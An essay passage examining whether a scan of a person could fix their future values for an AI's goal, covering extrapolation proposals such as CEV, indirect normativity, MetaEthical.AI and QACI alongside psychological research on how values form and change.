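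Wentworth assumes that neither the AI nor its designers can see the person's model directly. A scan that someone knew how to read would remove this obstacle by showing what Ines thinks the world contains and how much she cares about each part, but it wouldn't show what those parts correspond to in the actual world. The same gap exists between $N$ and Marta, except that for some of Ines's ideas, no surroundings would supply the missing correspondence.

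A commenter on Wentworth's essay argues that designers shouldn't choose a general translation themselves, because how to handle a mismatch depends on what the person wants. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and an AI could learn which ways of handling this they endorse. Suppose Ines at 20 hopes her dead grandmother's ghost is proud of her, and later stops believing in ghosts. She might decide that what matters is living up to her grandmother's standards, or she might stop caring about the matter. The scan could settle this in advance if she already had a view about what she would do. If she has never thought about it, the AI would have to ask her, and she might form the value while answering.

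## Reading a person's way of responding instead of their final values

Flint argues that when Ines is 20, some of the information about her aims at 50 is still out in the world. Defenders of the scan can agree, and their best reply is that the scan needs to contain only the way she responds to events, which someone else can supply. Ines at 20 may never have considered what she would care about if she stopped believing in ghosts, but a good enough scan could still show how she would react. Similarly, a chemist who knows the structure of sugar can say that a lump would dissolve in water even if it has never touched any.

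Write $V$ for her later values, $S$ for her physical state now and $E$ for everything she meets in between. Then

$$V = F(S, E),$$

where $F$ now covers the whole thirty years instead of one year at a time. The laws of nature determine $F$, which is the same for everyone. With Ines's own state in place of $S$, it becomes a rule that takes any course of experience and returns the values she would have at the end of it. This rule is her response function. It is a little like Fodor's rule for narrow content, but it takes years of events instead of present surroundings.

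Someone with the scan and a full diary of the next thirty years could work out what Ines wants at 50, but asking her would be easier. The more ambitious plan, extrapolation, is to work out what a person would want after more knowledge, time or reflection than they have had. An AI might work out what Ines would want after a century of study and good conversation, and then act on the result, but somebody would have to decide what she would study and who would talk to her.

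### How much the scan contains

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin, and anyone who sees how the coin lands gains one bit. The uncertainty about Ines's later values that remains after reading the scan has two parts:

$$H(V \mid S) = I(V; E \mid S) + H(V \mid S, E).$$

The left side is the remaining uncertainty. The first term on the right is the part someone would remove by learning what Ines meets, and the second is the part due to chance, which would remain. If $F$ gives exactly one result for each $S$ and $E$, the second term is zero.

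Suppose that Ines will end up either in law ($V = 0$) or in teaching ($V = 1$). Suppose also that $S$ and $E$ are independent, and that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

In the first case, $V$ always equals $S$, so experience makes no difference and the scan gives the full 1 bit. Flint describes a robot vacuum cleaner that works like this. If someone gave it a floor plan of the whole Earth, it might try to vacuum all of it, but its only goal would always be clean floors.

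In the second case, $V$ matches $S$ 90% of the time. One might expect the scan to give 0.9 of a bit, but the amount is

$$I(V; S) = 1 + 0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53.$$

Guessing without the scan would already be right half the time, and someone with the scan doesn't know which of their forecasts will be wrong. $E$ can't account for all of the other 0.47 of a bit. Two fair coins cannot by themselves produce an exception one time in ten, so chance must also be involved. For example, Ines might always follow $S$ when $E$ is 0 and follow it 80% of the time when $E$ is 1. Learning $E$ would then remove about 0.11 of a bit of uncertainty, and about 0.36 would be due to chance.

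In the third case, $V$ is 1 only when $S$ and $E$ differ. Suppose $S$ is whether Ines goes along with or defies the people around her, and $E$ is whether they praise law or teaching.

| Her temperament ($S$) | What people praise ($E$) | Where she ends up ($V$) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes along (0) | The law (0) | The law (0) |
| Goes along (0) | Teaching (1) | Teaching (1) |
| Defies (1) | The law (0) | Teaching (1) |
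| Defies (1) | Teaching (1) | The law (0) |

Someone who learns from the scan that Ines is defiant still has no idea which career she will choose. A diary of everything people said to her would be equally useless without the scan. $S$ and $E$ each give 0 bits about her career alone, but together they give 1 bit, so someone who already has the diary needs only the scan to know which career she will choose.

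How much is inside her also depends on the variety of experience she might have, so the question has no general answer, even for one person. If the people around Ines praise the law nine times out of ten, her career matches $S$ 90% of the time, and the same scan now gives 0.53 of a bit. If everyone she could meet praises the law, the scan gives the full bit.

Once the designers of an extrapolation scheme choose a course of experience $E^*$, the result $F(S, E^*)$ depends only on the scan $S$. They have replaced the events of her life with events they chose, which may make it look as though her later values were in the scan all along. In Flint's terms, the AI's guidance is still $g(x_R)$, with the chosen experience included in $g$.

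In real life, $S$ and $E$ aren't independent, because people choose much of what they encounter. A defiant Ines might leave the room when her friends start praising the law. A simulation would therefore need a world that reacts to her, which is much harder to build than a list of events.

### Growing up farther together

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes the best-known extrapolation scheme. In its simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, roughly what he would want if he knew better, is for box B. Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI should start by acting on the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind. This is what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together".

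The AI might start with a complete readout of each person's brain or an approximate model of their mind. It would combine this with other knowledge, such as the location of the diamond. A procedure that Yudkowsky calls the dynamic, which he leaves mostly unspecified, would then work out the volition.

Even the request to "know more" can require a choice of experiences. Fred lacks only one fact, so it makes little difference who tells him. But *Normative extrapolated volition* gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family and might change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Another speaker could describe the Capulets' crimes in detail, say equally true things, and leave that person keener on revenge. In cases like this, the AI has to decide which facts to present, how, and in what order.

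Yudkowsky added the clause about growing up together because he didn't want the AI to work out what people would become if they made their decisions alone in a padded cell. People predictably influence one another, and some of that influence makes them kinder, so the AI would also have to extrapolate their dealings with each other. Scans of everyone would include the headteacher, who is missing from a scan of Ines alone, and the simulation might bring the two women together. This answers much of Flint's argument about boundaries, since much of what Ines would meet is now inside the region that the AI examines. The simulated people would also have some say over $E$. Yudkowsky expects them to decide that some influences, such as the most appealing trash television, aren't worth including.

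Yudkowsky doesn't think every mind contains enough to extrapolate by itself. A six-month-old infant has no aim of becoming an adult human, and an AI that followed only the infant's own volition might turn the infant into something very strange. He points out that the idea of infants being destined to grow up comes from their genes and their parents. This is one reason he starts from the volition of humankind as a whole, so that other people's wishes count in deciding what an infant should become.

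Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures for extrapolations that are uncertain or in conflict. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Ines's volition has a large spread if it depends on whether she meets the headteacher. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. For example, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he is really acting from hatred, believes hatred never justifies killing, and would later be horrified by what he had done. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, and considers this a medium-distance extrapolation.

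As these measures increase, the AI should become more reluctant to act, and it should need much less evidence to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's remote future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. Where the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, the AI should keep the options open and wait. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. In the same paper, he reconsidered some of the rules about agreement and influence because they might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to correct.

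This caution is sensible, but it makes the scan less useful. If Ines's most important aims depend on encounters nobody can predict, the AI will mostly have to wait for her to live her life before it can find out what she wants. It would then learn from the events that Flint said were missing from the scan.

The programmers choose the first version of the dynamic, which can then rewrite or replace itself if humankind's volition calls for it. Yudkowsky admits that the programmers' choice could greatly affect the future, as could a bird chirping outside their window. Whether different starting points would lead to the same values is a separate question.

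It is also unclear who could check the result. Yudkowsky thinks a helpful friend shouldn't follow someone's supposed volition beyond the point where that person would readily agree. If the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept their answer. But he wants a powerful AI to look further ahead, because carrying out people's immediate wishes with that much power could be disastrous. He considers letting one broad-minded person see the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including by some of its moral progress. The judge might therefore reject an improvement because it was shocking, or make allowances for shock and accept a disaster.

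### A brain given centuries to think

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify a goal of this kind precisely. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of finding its goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano did not think he had adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, nobody had previously precisely specified a goal that an AI could pursue without restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences.

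*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) describes a proposal in which the designers first make a mathematical model of one person's brain, then specify an environment in which that brain would spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever utility function the brain finally produces. Nobody has to run the simulation before switching on the AI, because the simulation only serves to define the goal. Similarly, the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$ is easy to define but practically impossible to compute exactly. The AI would estimate what the brain would conclude and act on that estimate.

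In this proposal, the designers choose both the person and the experiences, and have to write down $E^*$ explicitly. This makes the proposal easier to criticise than one that leaves the experiences vague. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* criticises it because each decision about the model is also an ethical decision. For example, the designers might leave out hunger because hungry people are less generous and think less clearly. But people sympathise with the hungry partly because they have been hungry themselves, and a brain that has felt no hunger for three hundred years might stop caring about famine. The designers also have to decide how long the simulation runs, and hardly anyone has useful intuitions about the moral difference between two centuries of reflection and four.

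The objection seems right that these decisions could affect the result, but some are less arbitrary than others. People know quite a lot about the conditions in which they think well. At 20, Ines would probably want the AI to trust her conclusions after a good night's sleep and a talk with a well-informed friend more than her conclusions after three days awake. Such knowledge helps with short extrapolations, but much less with a simulation lasting centuries, because nobody has ever reflected for that long.

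Flint uses an imaginary history to show how designers could pass on mistakes they cannot see. Everyone in it believes that the planets determine people's fates. When researchers there build a simulated world for someone to grow wise in, they adjust it until it matches their idea of common sense. The person inside studies for a very long time and finds that everything confirms astrology. More reflection wouldn't help, because the error is in the experiences the person is reflecting on.

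A capable AI could avoid this mistake by building the simulation from its own knowledge of the world. The AI would find it harder to correct the designers' ideas about good company, fair argument and a healthy upbringing this way, because those ideas are partly about values. If the designers think wise people are always calm, they may fill the simulated world with calm companions and produce a person who never learns what anger at injustice is good for.

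### Separating good reasoning from distortion

MetaEthical.AI, a project by June Ku, tries to reduce the influence of the chosen experiences. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including adult human brains. The AI first looks for decision procedures that match the causal structure of a person's brain. It prefers a match that describes the person's behaviour compactly and makes them appear as reasonable as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that compactness alone cannot separate what people want from their mistakes, so the missing assumptions have to come from the requirement to see the person as reasonable and the evidence from inside the brain.

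The AI then looks for the standards by which the person decides what to value and how to make decisions. Ines, for example, might have a standard that she should not keep an opinion only because giving it up would be embarrassing. Ku first hoped to extract such standards from the brain and work with them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this. The AI would instead simulate many ways the person might develop and combine the results. Whoever specifies the simulations has to choose the person's circumstances, and Ku acknowledges that these circumstances also influence the person. The AI is meant to correct for this by discounting distortions, which are changes in values that do not come from satisfying the person's own standards for choosing values. Ku expects these to include changes caused by noise, bias or mere association.

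Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, doubts that people's fundamental norms determine their moral views. He thinks a person's environment plays a big part, especially its status games, the ways people in it gain and lose respect. Some of these games reward people for never reconsidering their moral views. Dai asks what the AI will do if many people want to freeze their views for this reason.

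Ku agrees that people's moral views often differ from what they would reach by reasoning correctly from their norms, partly because of status games. On Ku's account, the AI follows only the correct reasoning and ignores the other causes of people's views. It gives little weight to people's conscious desires unless the standards they rely on when reflecting support those desires. Ku adds that Dai's objection is a bigger problem for Christiano, whose scheme simulates the whole person, biases included. Over centuries in the strange conditions of the simulation, that person might grow wise, but they might also get stuck in their blind spots or slowly go mad.

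The reply works for some cases. If Ines at 20 refuses to consider any career except the law because her fellow students would laugh at her, and this is a bad reason by her own standards, the AI could discount the refusal. But after several years among those students, she might have adopted the standard that serious people don't revisit their choices. The scan would then find the students' influence among the standards that Ku uses to detect distortion. Ku can reply that her other standards might overrule this one, which is possible, but the same students could have shaped those too.

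The reply also leaves out part of the objection. Dai says that people's norms underdetermine their moral views, so two people could start from the same norms, reason without mistakes, and still disagree because they have had different experiences. If Ines values both fairness and loyalty and has never had to choose between them, one friend's dishonesty might teach her to put fairness first, while another friend's generosity might teach her to put loyalty first. Neither change has to involve bias. An AI that removed every distortion would still have to decide which friend she should meet, or how to combine the two results.

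### Asking one person many times

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) changes only one thing the person encounters, the contents of a file. At first, the AI does nothing except send a user at a computer a long file of random text. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back an answer. The AI then begins pursuing its goal, which depends on the answer the user *would* have sent if the file had contained a question instead.

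The random text is a placeholder. It is long enough that it is very unlikely to appear anywhere else by accident, so the AI can use it to identify this particular user on this particular day. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* expresses this as mathematics. The definition searches each possible universe for the exact text of the question and for a rule that would replace it with another text of the same length while leaving everything else unchanged. It prefers rules that are simple and quick to compute. It then follows the altered world forward to the user's reply. The designers set the first replacement question, which might ask for a good way to score actions. The reply has to contain a formal rule that scores each of the AI's possible actions, and the AI looks for an action that scores well.

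In Leake's original proposal, the answer to one question can become the next question, so each imagined version of the user can leave notes for the next, and the user doesn't have to solve ethics in a day. The designers choose the first question, and the imagined users decide what follows. The scheme doesn't require a scan of the user's brain, because the definition refers to the whole world on that day, including the user, the room and its books, and the AI uses whatever evidence it has to guess what would have happened. An index of writings on the scheme, *the QACI alignment plan*, lists it as a possible implementation of Yudkowsky's proposal or of a long period of reflection.

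Every imagined user starts from the same morning. This keeps them from going mad after centuries in a simulation, but it also limits what they can learn. Suppose Ines is the user at 20, and 11,000 versions of her each live one day, or about thirty years in total. Together they could write an excellent library about raising children, but none of them would have raised a child. If Paul is right about parenthood, each would be like Mary reading about red. A version who came to see something differently by evening could pass on her reasons, but not the change in herself. Leake suggests that designers could use longer intervals and several people. This would help with some of these problems, but even a month is much shorter than the time it takes to raise a child.

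*Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, the plan of the research group where Leake and Persson developed the formal version, accepts that the scheme gives the user power to put their own values into effect. If the people answering the questions wanted to fill the world with diamonds, the AI would do that. The scheme also gives the AI no built-in reason to consult the same person later. An AI that started from Ines at 20 would act on the conclusions of those young versions of her even if she objected at 50, unless they had told it to listen to her.

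### How far anyone can copy a brain

Nobody in 2026 can make the kind of brain scan these schemes require. In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. In 2025, another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Researchers make such maps by cutting preserved tissue into extremely thin slices and photographing them with electron microscopes, so Ines would not survive the procedure. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what her response function depends on, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes as she learns. Researchers have used the fly diagram to simulate parts of simple behaviours such as feeding and grooming, but simulating a person changing their mind about a career would be far harder.

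An AI might estimate someone's response function without copying their brain, just as people predict how a close friend will take bad news. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) notes that people care about far more than they can show in their actions, so an AI has to predict most of their values from a small sample. He argues that this is possible because human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others. An AI could therefore infer a person's values from their other values as well as from what they do. Suppose it knows that Ines hates to see children humiliated, and that she has come to believe that reading out marks in class humiliates them. It could infer that she would oppose this even if she has never mentioned it.

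This approach should work best for changes like Fred's, where a new belief alters what someone wants for reasons they would recognise. It is less promising for parenthood, which may change Ines without giving her reasons she could have understood beforehand.

The model also has to contain enough of the person. Flint imagines one that records only how often each word in his tweets follows each other word. It could produce sentences that sound a little like his, but he doubts that any method of extrapolation could make it wise. He doesn't know how much richer a model would have to be. Fluent imitation would be poor evidence that it was rich enough, since a model might reproduce someone's opinions without changing them as that person would. Its makers could test short extrapolations by using it to predict how Ines will react to a book or a new colleague, then checking a month later. They couldn't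 test a prediction of what she would want after a century of reflection, because she will never live through that century.

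## What studies of people show about how values form and change

Shorter stretches of a person's life are easier to study. Psychologists can compare twins, ask the same people about their values many years apart, and test whether a record of someone's values today predicts their later answers. Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires, so it shows what people say is important to them, which may differ from what guides their choices.

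### How people come to want new things

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory tries to explain how the brain builds values. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a value is an influence on decisions that particular situations activate. Pope and Turner call these influences shards and think reinforcement forms them. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, their brain's reward system responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the idea of telling a joke. Over time, the person develops a lasting inclination towards friendship in relevant situations.

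If Ines came to love teaching in this way, hearing the shy boy read his first sentence aloud rewarded her for whatever she had just done to help him. A scan of her at 20 couldn't have contained her shard for teaching, but it would have contained the reward system that later built it. Shard theory therefore fits both Flint's view that encounters form intentions and the plan of scanning Ines for how she would respond to events.

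Under this theory, her present values are harder to read, because a scan would have to show when each shard becomes active as well as which shards she has. She might care intensely about fairness in a classroom and hardly think about it at her dinner table. There is some evidence that values depend on the situation in this way. *The Stability and Variability of Values* (Yue, Huang and colleagues, 2020) mentions research in which people who belong to two cultures express the values of whichever culture the researchers have just reminded them of.

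Pope and Turner argue mainly from neuroscience and machine learning. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) is more useful for experiments on how animals and children acquire new ends. It describes a study in which rats repeatedly saw a visual signal just before they received sugar water. The researchers then gave the rats sugar water with a chemical that made them ill, so the rats no longer wanted sugar water. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the signal. They can't have been pressing it to get sugar water, so they had apparently come to value the signal for its own sake. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement.

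Values can also form through imitation. Giving children aged three to five a plastic disc whenever they got a task right made no difference to how well they did. After they watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to earn them, the discs did improve their performance. Rigoli and Lennon think the children inferred that their peers wanted discs and came to want them too. The children may instead have decided that a disc meant an adult was pleased with them, and valued it only as a sign of that approval. Rigoli and Lennon admit that the same question is open for adults. Someone who copies a celebrity's haircut may have come to like it, or may only want to be admired.

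The rats pose a difficulty for Petersen's argument that final values can't be learned, because they acquired a new end without correcting an old one against any standard. He could answer that the rats merely changed and learned nothing about what was worth having. That seems right, since the signal no longer led to anything they wanted. But an AI relying on an old scan of Ines would be equally out of date whether she had learned something or only changed.

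Rigoli and Lennon use both routes to explain how culture shapes values. The way a society works determines what its members see rewarded and punished, so a change in society tends to produce new values, while imitation of other people slows the change. French serfs whose lord punished disobedience might come to value obedience for its own sake. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, the surviving peasants could demand better terms from their landlords, and some historians think this led them to want freedom. The article presents a theoretical framework and reports no new data. Another explanation for its historical example is that the peasants had always wanted freedom and now had a chance of getting it.

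### What twin studies measure

In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that shard theory gives genes too small a role. He reads the theory as claiming that people are born with a few crude rewards and develop almost all their values from experience. He cites studies showing that genetic differences partly explain why people differ in their political, moral and religious values. He adds that the influence of genes on many traits grows as people get older, whereas he would expect it to shrink if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth.

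Twin studies supply most of this evidence. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins have more similar values than fraternal twins, genes are a likely reason. Write $r_{MZ}$ for the correlation between identical twins' scores on some value and $r_{DZ}$ for the correlation between fraternal twins' scores. The simplest method divides the differences between people into three parts:

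$$h^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}), \qquad c^2 = 2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ}, \qquad e^2 = 1 - r_{MZ}.$$

The first part, $h^2$, is heritability, the share associated with genetic differences. The second is the share due to surroundings that make twins in the same family alike, and the third is everything else. If identical twins correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins at 0.25, heritability is 40%, shared surroundings account for 5%, and everything else accounts for 55%.

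Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published twin studies of human values in *Beyond culture and the family* (2020). For most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins, and the statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. The environment that family members share generally had weaker effects, while the environment they don't share contributed to every value. *All in the genes dba All in the family* (2017) reproduces the abstract of a study of 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents. In that study, the children resembled their parents mainly because of inherited genes, but the largest source of differences in values was experience that family members did not share.

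These results count against the common idea that parents pass on their values mostly by example. They allow for a large influence from people like the headteacher, which would belong to the unshared part. But that part would also include any errors in measuring values, since a twin who ticks the wrong box would wrongly appear to differ from the other.

The estimates also depend on assumptions. The simple method assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* describes family data for which comparing twins gave a heritability of 0.56. A model that also used adoptees, foster parents and other relatives gave 0.33, with an almost equally large role for cultural transmission. Part of the gap arose because identical twins did have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins. The range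 in Twito and Knafo-Noam's review is therefore good evidence that genes matter, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

Even an exact heritability figure would describe differences within a population. A heritability of 40% does not mean that 40% of Ines's respect for fairness comes from her genes, or that her DNA encodes it. Genes build hands with five fingers, but the heritability of the number of fingers is low because most people who have fewer lost them in accidents. The philosopher Ned Block points out that wearing earrings was highly heritable when only women wore them, even though no gene contained anything about earrings, because nearly all the difference between people who wore them and people who didn't went with a difference in chromosomes.

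Block's example also shows how genes can act through a person's surroundings. If a genetic tendency makes Ines defiant, and she loses a job in a law firm because of it and ends up at a school, that result will count as partly genetic in a twin study, even though it also depended on the firm and the school. Twin studies also reveal little about influences that everyone shares. Researchers usually compare twins within one country, and if every child there is brought up to admire judges, that upbringing explains none of the differences between the children, even if it strongly influences them all.

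Pope guessed, in reply to Miller, that genes account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He describes shard theory as mostly about how genes can have this influence. For instance, a brain has to learn the concept of death, and nobody can predict where in the brain that concept will end up. Pope and Turner infer that genes can't simply connect the concept to fear. Miller objected that by this reasoning, genes couldn't build a spine either, but the comparison is weak because a spine doesn't have to be learned. A commenter on Miller's essay also thought that if genes give people a specific fear of death, they probably work less directly, through learning.

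According to Pope, people can inherit different reward systems, which keep shaping what they learn throughout their lives. This would explain why the influence of genes can grow with age. Similarly, a new reinforcement-learning program acts at random. Its reward function is fixed from the start but comes to govern its behaviour only as it learns.

Miller's evidence refutes the idea that people start out with interchangeable minds, but not the version of shard theory that Pope defends. It also gives only modest support to the idea of a fixed core. If Ines inherited a temperament that makes children's company unusually rewarding, she already had it at 20, and a good enough scan might have detected it. But the temperament would be part of how she responds to children, and she could have had it all her life without ever wanting to teach.

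### Rank order and average level

Most long-term research on values uses a framework from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It arranges ten broad values in a circle, with values that tend to go together placed near each other and values that conflict placed on opposite sides. Security, conformity and tradition, which Schwartz calls conservation values, are opposite self-direction and stimulation. Universalism and benevolence, which concern other people's welfare, are opposite power and achievement.

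A value can be stable in its average across a group or in how the group's members rank on it. If everyone in a country came to care slightly more about security, the average would rise, but the people who cared most about it would still care most. If half came to care more and the other half less, the average might stay the same while many people changed rank. Only the second kind of change makes an old record a poor guide to how people differ from one another.

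Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, asked 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 about nine of these values seven times between 2008 and 2020. The correlation between people's positions on a value in 2008 and in 2020 averaged 0.44, where 1 would mean that nobody had changed places and 0 that the first and last positions were unrelated. Among Millennials, the youngest group and roughly Ines's age at the start, the average was 0.34. Four of the Millennials' values show that one kind of stability can occur without the other.

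| Value | Millennials' average, 2008 to 2020 | Correlation between 2008 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Little change | 0.25 |
| Conformity | Little change | 0.42 |
| Self-direction | Rose | 0.27 |
| Stimulation | Fell | 0.43 |

The average importance this generation placed on achievement was stable between 2008 and 2020, but the young people who cared most about it in 2008 were often not the ones who cared most in 2020. The desire for stimulation fell on average, but people who wanted more of it than their peers in 2008 were comparatively likely to do so in 2020.

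These correlations understate how stable people's values were, because questionnaires are imprecise. The average correlation was only 0.53 between 2008 and 2009, not much higher than the 0.44 over the whole period, and few people can have changed their values that much in one year and then almost stopped changing. If values hardly changed in that first year, the whole-period correlation without measurement error would be roughly 0.44 divided by 0.53, or about 0.83. The same correction gives about 0.64 for Millennials, if they answered as reliably as everyone else. A good record of a person at 20 would therefore probably tell us a fair amount about their values at 32, but a lot would remain uncertain.

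Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked their own nine values at the beginning and the end. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.61 for the whole sample and 0.48 for Millennials, but it varied widely between people. A quarter of the sample had a correlation above 0.83, so their priorities had hardly changed, while at least one person's order had almost completely reversed. For a quarter of Millennials, the correlation was below 0.30. An AI that relied on old scans would therefore serve many people well and some badly, and we can't tell from the averages which group Ines would be in.

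Studies in Germany followed people for even longer. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years, starting at an average age of 28, and from a representative panel of 19,566 people over 26 years, starting at an average age of 21. All the broad groups of values changed until about age 40. People came to care more about the welfare of others and conservation values, and less about power and achievement. The researchers conclude that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than in childhood and adolescence.

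How stable someone's values seem depends a good deal on which values the researchers ask about. The representative panel used substitutes for Schwartz's own questions, and two of those for conservation values asked how important it was to have children and a happy partnership. Ines's score on this measure would probably change a lot between 20 and 50. Her score on the activists' questionnaire, which asked about social order, politeness and respect for tradition, might not change at all.

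Studies that use broad categories are also more likely to find that values are stable, just as a fixed core is easier to defend when it is described vaguely. Ines could have given the same answers about fairness, helpfulness and achievement as a trainee lawyer and as a teacher.

Few studies follow people long enough to show much about how values form and change. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* identifies only two earlier studies of adult values over a large part of the lifespan, the Dutch and German ones. Neither lasted the thirty years between Ines's scan and her life in the village. People who drop out may also lead less settled lives than those who stay, which would make values look more stable than they are.

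A more basic problem is that stable answers don't show what keeps them stable. Most of the Dutch participants presumably had the same country, language and family in 2020 as in 2008, and many had the same job. Their values may have lasted because something inside them was fixed, or because their surroundings kept supporting those values. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* mentions evidence that personality traits predict later values better than values predict later traits. This suggests that temperament helps keep values stable, but surroundings could easily do so too. A powerful AI might change people's work, social lives and daily habits far more than twelve ordinary years in the Netherlands did, so a forecast of their values based on ordinary lives could fail when the AI relied on it.

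### Moving abroad, joining the police, having a child

Studies of people whose surroundings do change are therefore more informative, though they are usually smaller and shorter. Yue and colleagues list migration among the kinds of event that can alter values. New parents come to care more about conservation values. People who have changed their behaviour sometimes adjust their values to justify it, as Ines might have done after repeatedly agreeing to cover classes. In one study, adolescents who received persuasive facts came to care more about self-direction and universalism and less about security and conformity.

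This list makes the effects sound more uniform than they are. Yue and colleagues cite research on parenthood by Lönnqvist and colleagues, which found the shift towards conservation values in new mothers. Lönnqvist's group also followed Ingrian Finns who moved from Russia to Finland, and reported a "rebound effect", in which values that had changed soon after the move partly returned to their earlier levels. Measuring these migrants only once, soon after the move, would have overestimated the lasting change in their values.

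People also choose many of their transitions. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study that measured the values of police trainees in England before their training and again nine months later. Trainees who already cared about certain values were more likely to develop those values further than trainees who cared about opposing ones. The same course moved different people in different directions, as one would expect if people have different response functions. This result also makes it hard to separate the effect of police work from the effect of being someone who wants to join the police.

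Some values seem to resist outside influence. Yue and colleagues discuss "protected values", which people refuse to trade for money or other benefits. In one brain-imaging study, participants rated their agreement with statements of value and then learned how many other people disagreed with them. When they still held to a protected value, they showed more activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex that other researchers have linked to retrieving rules. Yue and colleagues infer that people treat these values as absolute rules and part of who they are, and so don't weigh the costs and benefits of keeping them.

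Luther's refusal to recant looks like a protected value, and a scan that could identify such values would be useful. But activity in one brain region is weak evidence for any particular way of thinking, because each region does many things. Calling protected values stable is also partly circular, since researchers select them by their resistance to trade-offs. An hour of disagreement from strangers is a much milder test of a value's stability than thirty years of marriage, work and raising children.

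### Whether people can foresee their own changes

People tend to underestimate how much they will change, which gives Ines's designers a reason not to rely on the scan just because she says at 20 that she expects to change little. In studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked some participants how much their personality, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others how much these would change over the next ten. They then compared the predictions of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older. Thirty-year-olds, for example, remembered more change than twenty-year-olds expected. This was true at every age, although older people both remembered and expected less change than younger people did. The researchers called this the "end of history illusion".

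In a smaller study, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time. Other people said they would pay only $80 on average to see the band they had liked best ten years earlier perform now. People apparently overpay for future experiences because they expect to keep their present tastes.

Critics have questioned whether this is an illusion about the future, because the participants who looked back may have exaggerated how much they had changed. For personality, the researchers compared remembered change with the change measured in another study, which had tested people twice about ten years apart, and the two were similar in size. They had no such check for values. The illusion may also vary between cultures, as Haas and Omura (2022) found less of it in Japan than in the United States.

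Another objection is statistical. Suppose Ines rates the importance of tradition at 5 out of 10 and knows her rating will change by two points, but is equally likely to end up at 3 or at 7. Her best single forecast is still 5, so she seems to predict no change. The researchers anticipated this and asked another group only how much they had changed, or would change, as people. The expected change was still smaller than the remembered change, so ignorance of the direction cannot be the whole explanation.

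The finding is strong enough that Ines's confidence is a poor reason to trust an old scan. But it doesn't show how much her values will change, because it mainly compares some people's memories with other people's predictions. The Dutch and German studies are better evidence of that because they measured the same people repeatedly.

### Preferences that form during the question

All these studies assume that people have values to report before anyone asks. Many psychologists think that people often have no stored answer and instead form one while answering, which is called a constructed preference.

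In a classic 1971 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets. In a typical pair, the safer bet gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The riskier bet gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Each was worth about $3.85 on average. Many students chose to play the safer bet but asked a higher price for the riskier one when they had to price each bet. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this with every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

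Someone with a settled ranking of the two bets should favor the same one whether choosing between them or pricing them. The usual explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while pricing draws attention to the size of the prize, since prices and prizes are both amounts of money. The result has held up unusually well. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the original experiments were badly designed, ran their own in 1979 to show this, and found the reversals too. In a related and better-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for wine and chocolates, but later attempts to replicate it often found a much smaller effect.

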